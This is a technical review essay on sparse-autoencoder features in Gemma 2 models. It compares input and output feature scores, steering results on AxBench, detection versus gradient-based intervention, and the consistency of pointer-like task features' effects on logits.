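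The input score compares this list with $T$, the tokens that activate the feature most strongly in 20 to 100 passages. For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and steer it strongly with the feature. They then check how far this promotes whichever word on the list now ranks highest:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|T \cap \ell|}{|T|}, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

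Here $r$ is the word's rank among the model's predictions, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, input scores were high and output scores were close to zero. In the last third, the pattern was reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low. Few features scored high on both.

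Two of their examples show the difference. A layer-8 feature is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Strong steering with it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer-22 feature with an output score of 0.81 has "hair" and its variants on its list. Steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

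The output score also helped to pick features for steering. The researchers let the model continue 50 prompts and counted how many words from a feature's list appeared in each continuation. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Some of this gain is built in, because the score and the count use the same word list. AxBench, a steering benchmark in which a language model rates the text from 0 to 2, is a more independent test. These are results for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B:

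| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench first reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Only features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the topic in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues describe is relative to the first row. Compared with their own rerun, filtering raised the rating by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found only a modest benefit from the output score in the same model. They chose features by how well each feature's activity matched the topic tags on forum posts, and these features steered about as well as a light form of fine-tuning but worse than prompting. Activity can therefore be a good guide to a feature's effect, at least when the goal is to make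 a model write about a topic.

### How far detection and execution fit this division

Detection features resemble input features because they respond to a completed pair the model has just processed. Execution features resemble output features because they are active just before the answer and change it. The match is loose, though, because Arad and colleagues define their categories by comparing a feature with its own word list, whereas Kharlapenko and colleagues define theirs by where in an example a feature is active.

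An antonym execution feature would probably get a low output score even if it worked perfectly. The list of 20 words for its direction can hardly include every possible opposite, and the prompt "In my experience," contains no query for it to act on. Its input score should also be low, because it is active on arrows and on words like "and". Arad and colleagues found that features in middle layers score low on both measures, and suggest that these features play intermediate roles. The execution features in Gemma 2 2B are in this range, at layer 16 of 26. A feature for "foreign text comes next" might score higher, since its list could contain foreign words. Nobody appears to have calculated either score for a known task feature, although the Gemma 2 dictionaries are public.

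Detection features fit the distinction between input and output features even less well. Steering with a pure input feature should do little, but adding a detection feature at the dummy output "Y" lowers the loss on the answer to a later query. A feature can respond to what the model has read and still influence what it writes several tokens later, an effect that a test on one short neutral prompt could easily miss.

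### Recognising an answer and causing it

Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, compared detection and intervention on 15 tasks in ten models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters. For each concept, they used several methods, each producing a single direction. They measured how well each direction picked out examples of the concept and how much adding or subtracting it changed the probability of the target word. They limited the strength of the intervention so that the model's general performance on text barely dropped.

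Directions made from activations were best at detection, while intervention worked best with directions made from gradients. The gradient is the slope of the loss on the target word, so it shows which change would make that word more likely. When the researchers added averaged directions of each kind to the residual stream, the gradient directions had about twice the effect, provided the researchers chose a suitable layer for each concept. Single SAE features, which they chose for detection, had the weakest effect of all the methods, changing the target word's probability by 5 percentage points on average.

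Part of the reason is the position the activations are taken from. If two texts differ only in whether the next word is "he" or "she", the model's activations are identical until it reads that word. A method that compares activations therefore has to use the word's own position, but an intervention has to act before the model produces the word. Detection and execution features are also one token apart. When Drechsel and Herbold chose SAE features from the earlier position, detection became worse in most models and the average effect rose from 5 to 7.5 points. Position evidently matters, but most of the gap to the gradient methods remained.

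Task vector cleaning differs from this SAE baseline in both respects. It starts from activations at the arrow, before the answer, and uses the gradient of the task loss to decide which features to keep. That may be why single execution features steer in-context tasks reasonably well, while the SAE features in this baseline did poorly. But the experiments use different measures, so their effect sizes aren't comparable.

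### Features that are active in nearly every prompt of a task

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* approaches task features from the side of activity. The researchers studied the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with three SAEs, each with about 65,000 features. One uses the ReLU. Another, TopK, keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each activation. The third, Matryoshka Batch TopK, fixes that number only on average and is trained so that smaller parts of the dictionary also work by themselves. They used four in-context tasks:

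| Task | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Literal Sequence Copying | a random word list contains "all berry enlarged" and later ends in "all berry" | "enlarged" |
| Word Content | the prompt links "produce" and "smell" to the label "find", and the query contains both words | "find" |
| PrOntoQA | the prompt says that every "storpist" is a "stopin", then asks about a new storpist | "stopin" |
| Token Translation | after pairs such as "chair" and "Stuhl", the query is "apple" | "Apfel" |

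In the first three tasks, the words are random or invented, so the answer depends entirely on the prompt. The researchers call features for such operations pointer-like. Translation is a mixed case, since the prompt specifies the languages but the German word has to come from the model's training. For comparison, the researchers used value-like features, which relate to stored facts such as the country a city belongs to.

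Each task has 50,000 examples in 1,000 prompt families, where a family is one fixed set of demonstrations or rules with 50 queries. The model answers all of them correctly. A feature counts as pointer-like if it is active widely enough at the last token before the answer. It has to be active in 90% or more of the task's examples overall, and nine out of ten families must each have it active for 90% or more of their queries. This rule removes features that respond only to particular words. The number left depends on the SAE:

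| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal Sequence Copying | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Word Content | 25 | 9 | 14 |
| PrOntoQA | 78 | 22 | 20 |
| Token Translation | 27 | 14 | 16 |

A feature can be active in every prompt without contributing anything, so the researchers set all the selected features to zero at the last token and measured accuracy. As a control, they removed equally many other features with similar frequency and strength of activation, and repeated this 20 times. The table gives the accuracy after removing the selected features, followed by the average for the controls:

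| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal Sequence Copying | 95.7% / 98.3% | 65.1% / 95.7% | 64.3% / 95.8% |
| Word Content | 76.5% / 93.4% | 18.4% / 93.6% | 19.9% / 94.7% |
| PrOntoQA | 71.3% / 94.4% | 47.1% / 95.7% | 17.9% / 92.1% |
| Token Translation | 89.9% / 98.7% | 72.9% / 98.2% | 66.0% / 97.5% |

The selected features have a larger effect than the controls in all 12 cases. The effect is much smaller with the ReLU dictionary, even though that dictionary usually has more selected features. It may spread the same information over other features that don't meet the 90% rule.

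The controls can't match the task features perfectly. The rule takes every feature that is active widely enough, so any feature left for a control must be less common in the task's prompts or less evenly spread among them. Removing several important features at once may also damage the model in general. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026), a model could do without any one of three features, but suppressing all three together reduced its answers on unrelated tasks to placeholder text. Distorting the residual stream equally along random directions did no such harm. To rule out general damage here, the researchers would need to remove one task's features and test the model on others, as Kharlapenko and colleagues did with their circuits.

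### Features shared between unrelated tasks

Some of the selected features recur across tasks. The researchers measured overlap as the number of features two sets share, divided by the number of distinct features across both. The highest value, 0.40, was for copying and Word Content with the TopK dictionary, which means their sets of five and nine features share four. In the Matryoshka dictionary, Word Content has an overlap of 0.36 with translation and 0.31 with PrOntoQA, which means eight shared features in each case. The highest overlap in the ReLU dictionary was 0.13.

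This suggests that the model has some common machinery for in-context tasks, alongside features for particular ones, but the overlap could also come from the prompts' shared format. Copying a random word and translating "apple" are different tasks that both use earlier parts of the prompt to determine the answer. In both, the model is also about to give a one-word answer in a repetitive prompt, and a feature for that situation would pass the 90% rule on every task. Kharlapenko and colleagues kept finding such features for repeated patterns in their task vectors.

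None of the features for in-context tasks belongs to the value-like set. For the ReLU dictionary, this is unlikely to be chance, because the value-like set contains 12,900 features, about a fifth of the total, and a random set of 78 features would share about 15 with it. But the selection methods could explain the lack of overlap. The researchers found value-like features by swapping activations between prompts about two cities, such as Paris and Tokyo, and keeping the features that changed the country. Swapping a feature that has the same activation in both prompts changes nothing, so this method would exclude features that are always on.

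### Comparing the effects of one feature across prompts

To see whether a feature has a consistent effect, the researchers removed it in up to 64 prompts where it was active and recorded how every logit changed. They call the method Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. For feature $j$ in prompt $c$, the effect is

$$\Delta_j^{(c)} = \text{logits}\big(\hat{x}^{(c)} - f_j^{(c)} d_j\big) - \text{logits}\big(\hat{x}^{(c)}\big)$$

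where $\hat{x}^{(c)}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of the activation, $f_j^{(c)}$ the feature's activation and $d_j$ its direction. Both runs use the reconstruction, so the SAE's error doesn't affect the comparison. The researchers then scale each effect to length 1, written $v^{(c)}$, and average the cosine similarity over all pairs of prompts:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{c \neq c'} v^{(c)} \cdot v^{(c')}$$

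If $C$ is at least 0.80, the feature has one stable direction. Otherwise, the method looks for other patterns, such as effects that lie along one line but in opposite directions, form a few clusters, or stay within a space of at most eight dimensions. These are the results for the four tasks and three dictionaries combined:

| Result | Features |
|---|---|
| No defined geometry | 159 |
| Diffuse or high-dimensional | 74 |
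| One stable direction | 3 |
| A few dimensions | 3 |

The total of 239 counts a feature once for each task that selects it. "No defined geometry" means that there was enough data, but the effects did not meet the criteria for any ordered pattern or for a diffuse one. The researchers warn against extending their conclusions to these features, so the description of pointer-like effects as mostly diffuse is based only on the 80 features with a defined result, 74 of which were diffuse. Stable directions are rare across the whole set, since only three of the 239 features passed that test, none of them from translation.

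Value-like features passed this test even less often. Of the 10,632 with enough data, 25 (0.2%) had one stable direction, compared with 1.3% of pointer-like features. Value-like features differed from pointer-like ones in having effects that occupied a few dimensions, which was true of 14% to 36% of them, depending on the SAE.

Inconsistent effects may be normal for SAE features in models of this size, not specific to task features. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) steered with features unrelated to in-context tasks and measured the similarity between each prompt's change in logits and the average change. Ignoring sign, the similarity was about 0.8 to 0.9 in Pythia-70M and 0.5 to 0.6 in GPT-2 small, but only about 0.2 in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The Gemma features also came from layer 12, though from a different SAE. Duan used a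 low steering strength on encyclopedia text, so stronger steering might give more consistent results.

### A varying direction can still be a real task effect

A feature for "give the opposite" has to make "slow" more likely after "fast" and "small" more likely after "big", so its effect on a given word has to change with the prompt. These results therefore may not count against execution features, which lower the loss on a whole task when a researcher adds one fixed direction. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* gives the same explanation for copying, where the word to promote also changes with the prompt.

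A simplified case shows how strongly this affects the test. Suppose that removing a feature lowers the logit of the correct answer by $a$ and also changes the logits of other words by a fixed pattern of length $b$, such as a general decrease for adjectives. For two prompts with different answers, the similarity between the effects is

$$\frac{b^2}{a^2 + b^2}$$

which reaches 0.80 only if $b$ is at least twice $a$. A pure antonym feature, with $b = 0$, would score 0 although the model needs it equally in every prompt. A feature that promotes adjectives in general and does nothing for the correct one would score 1. The task loss gives the opposite verdict. If the pure antonym feature raises the correct logit by 2 in every prompt, it multiplies the odds of the correct word by about 7.

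The same reasoning may explain why value-like features more often have effects in a few dimensions. The city and country data repeats a few answers, whereas the copying prompts use random words. Sixty-four prompts with 64 different answers would give the antonym feature 64 separate directions, far above the limit of eight. Testing pointer-like features on prompts that share only five or six answers would show how much of the difference is due to the features themselves.

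The measure also gives every word equal weight, including the many thousands the model would never choose. Suppose removing a feature lowers the correct word's logit by 2 and randomly shifts the logit of each of the 256,000 words in the vocabulary by 0.05. The random shifts have a combined length of about 25, so they almost entirely determine the direction of the effect, yet they hardly change the answer. Scaling every effect to the same length makes this problem worse, because a feature whose removal barely matters then counts as much as an important one. The joint ablations had large effects, but single features may have had small ones if other features could take over, as in the case Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe.

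The way features were selected also explains some of the contrast. Each family of translation prompts has its own pair of languages, and a feature must be active in 90% of families to be selected. This favours features common to many languages, like the "English to a foreign language" feature in Gemma 1 2B, and excludes any that are active only for French. The effects of the remaining features have to vary most, because these features support a German word in one prompt and a French word in another. Kharlapenko and colleagues selected features by their effect on the loss for one pair of languages at a time, so they could find both general and language-specific features.

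*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* concludes that fixed vectors may be insufficient for controlling operations such as copying, and that steering may have to adapt to the prompt. This seems too pessimistic for many simple tasks. Hendel and colleagues found that a task vector, which is fixed, could preserve most of a model's accuracy on queries with different answers. The later layers adapt its effect to each query by combining the two.

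Drechsel and Herbold provide further evidence from a task where the answer depends on the prompt. Given "As Carl and Maria left the consulate, Carl gave a fridge to", the model should continue with "Maria", the name that appeared only once. Although the correct name differs between prompts, interventions on this task had some of the largest effects in their study, especially with gradient methods. Some of those methods change the model's weights instead of its activations, but each makes the same change for every prompt. Looking up a value in a short list of keys and values was harder, and some methods could barely detect the concept. How well one fixed change works therefore seems to depend on the operation.

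### What remains in tension

The argument from changing answers works best for antonyms and less well for features that seem to promote a kind of output, such as "past tense next" or capital cities. These features should promote roughly the same words in every prompt, which would make $b$ large and the direction fairly stable. If they are common among task features, three stable directions out of 239 is surprisingly few. The choice of tasks may explain the low count, since random words and invented terms have no kind of output to promote, and the translation prompts mix languages. Nobody has applied the test to the grammar and factual tasks that the idea of output-type features is based on.

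Doing so would also help determine whether an execution feature represents a relation or only a kind of output, which steering has not settled. A past-tense feature's direction should change with the verb in the query if the feature converts that verb, but stay stable across many verbs if it merely promotes past-tense verbs. The capital-city feature 16315 in Gemma 2 2B would be a good first test, because its dictionary is public and because a capital-city detector and a country-to-capital feature would lower the loss in much the same way.

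The shared features are harder to reconcile with the steering heatmap, where most of the strong execution features help only one task. Four of the five TopK features for copying were also selected for Word Content, so the drop in copying accuracy to 65.1% comes mostly from shared features unless the fifth causes nearly all of it. Both findings could be true if shared features make a model use its prompt and task-specific features determine what it does with the prompt. A shared feature would then have no demonstrations to draw on in a zero-shot prompt, so steering would not reveal its effect. Cleaning would tend to discard it, and the short lists of execution features would leave out part of what the model needs when it does have demonstrations.

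Neither set of experiments has measured whether a feature supports the correct answer in each individual prompt. Average loss can hide prompts where the feature does harm, and similarity between changes in logits doesn't depend on which word is correct. Predicting a feature's behaviour from its other properties would be unreliable. In Gemma 2 2B, Duan's predictions of how stable a feature's effect would be had a correlation of about 0.4 with the measured stability, and almost none when stability was measured without regard to sign. But the data stored from the geometry experiments should be enough to answer the question for their four tasks, because it can be used to recover the change in every logit, including the correct word's. The researchers could therefore report how often removing a feature made the correct word less likely.
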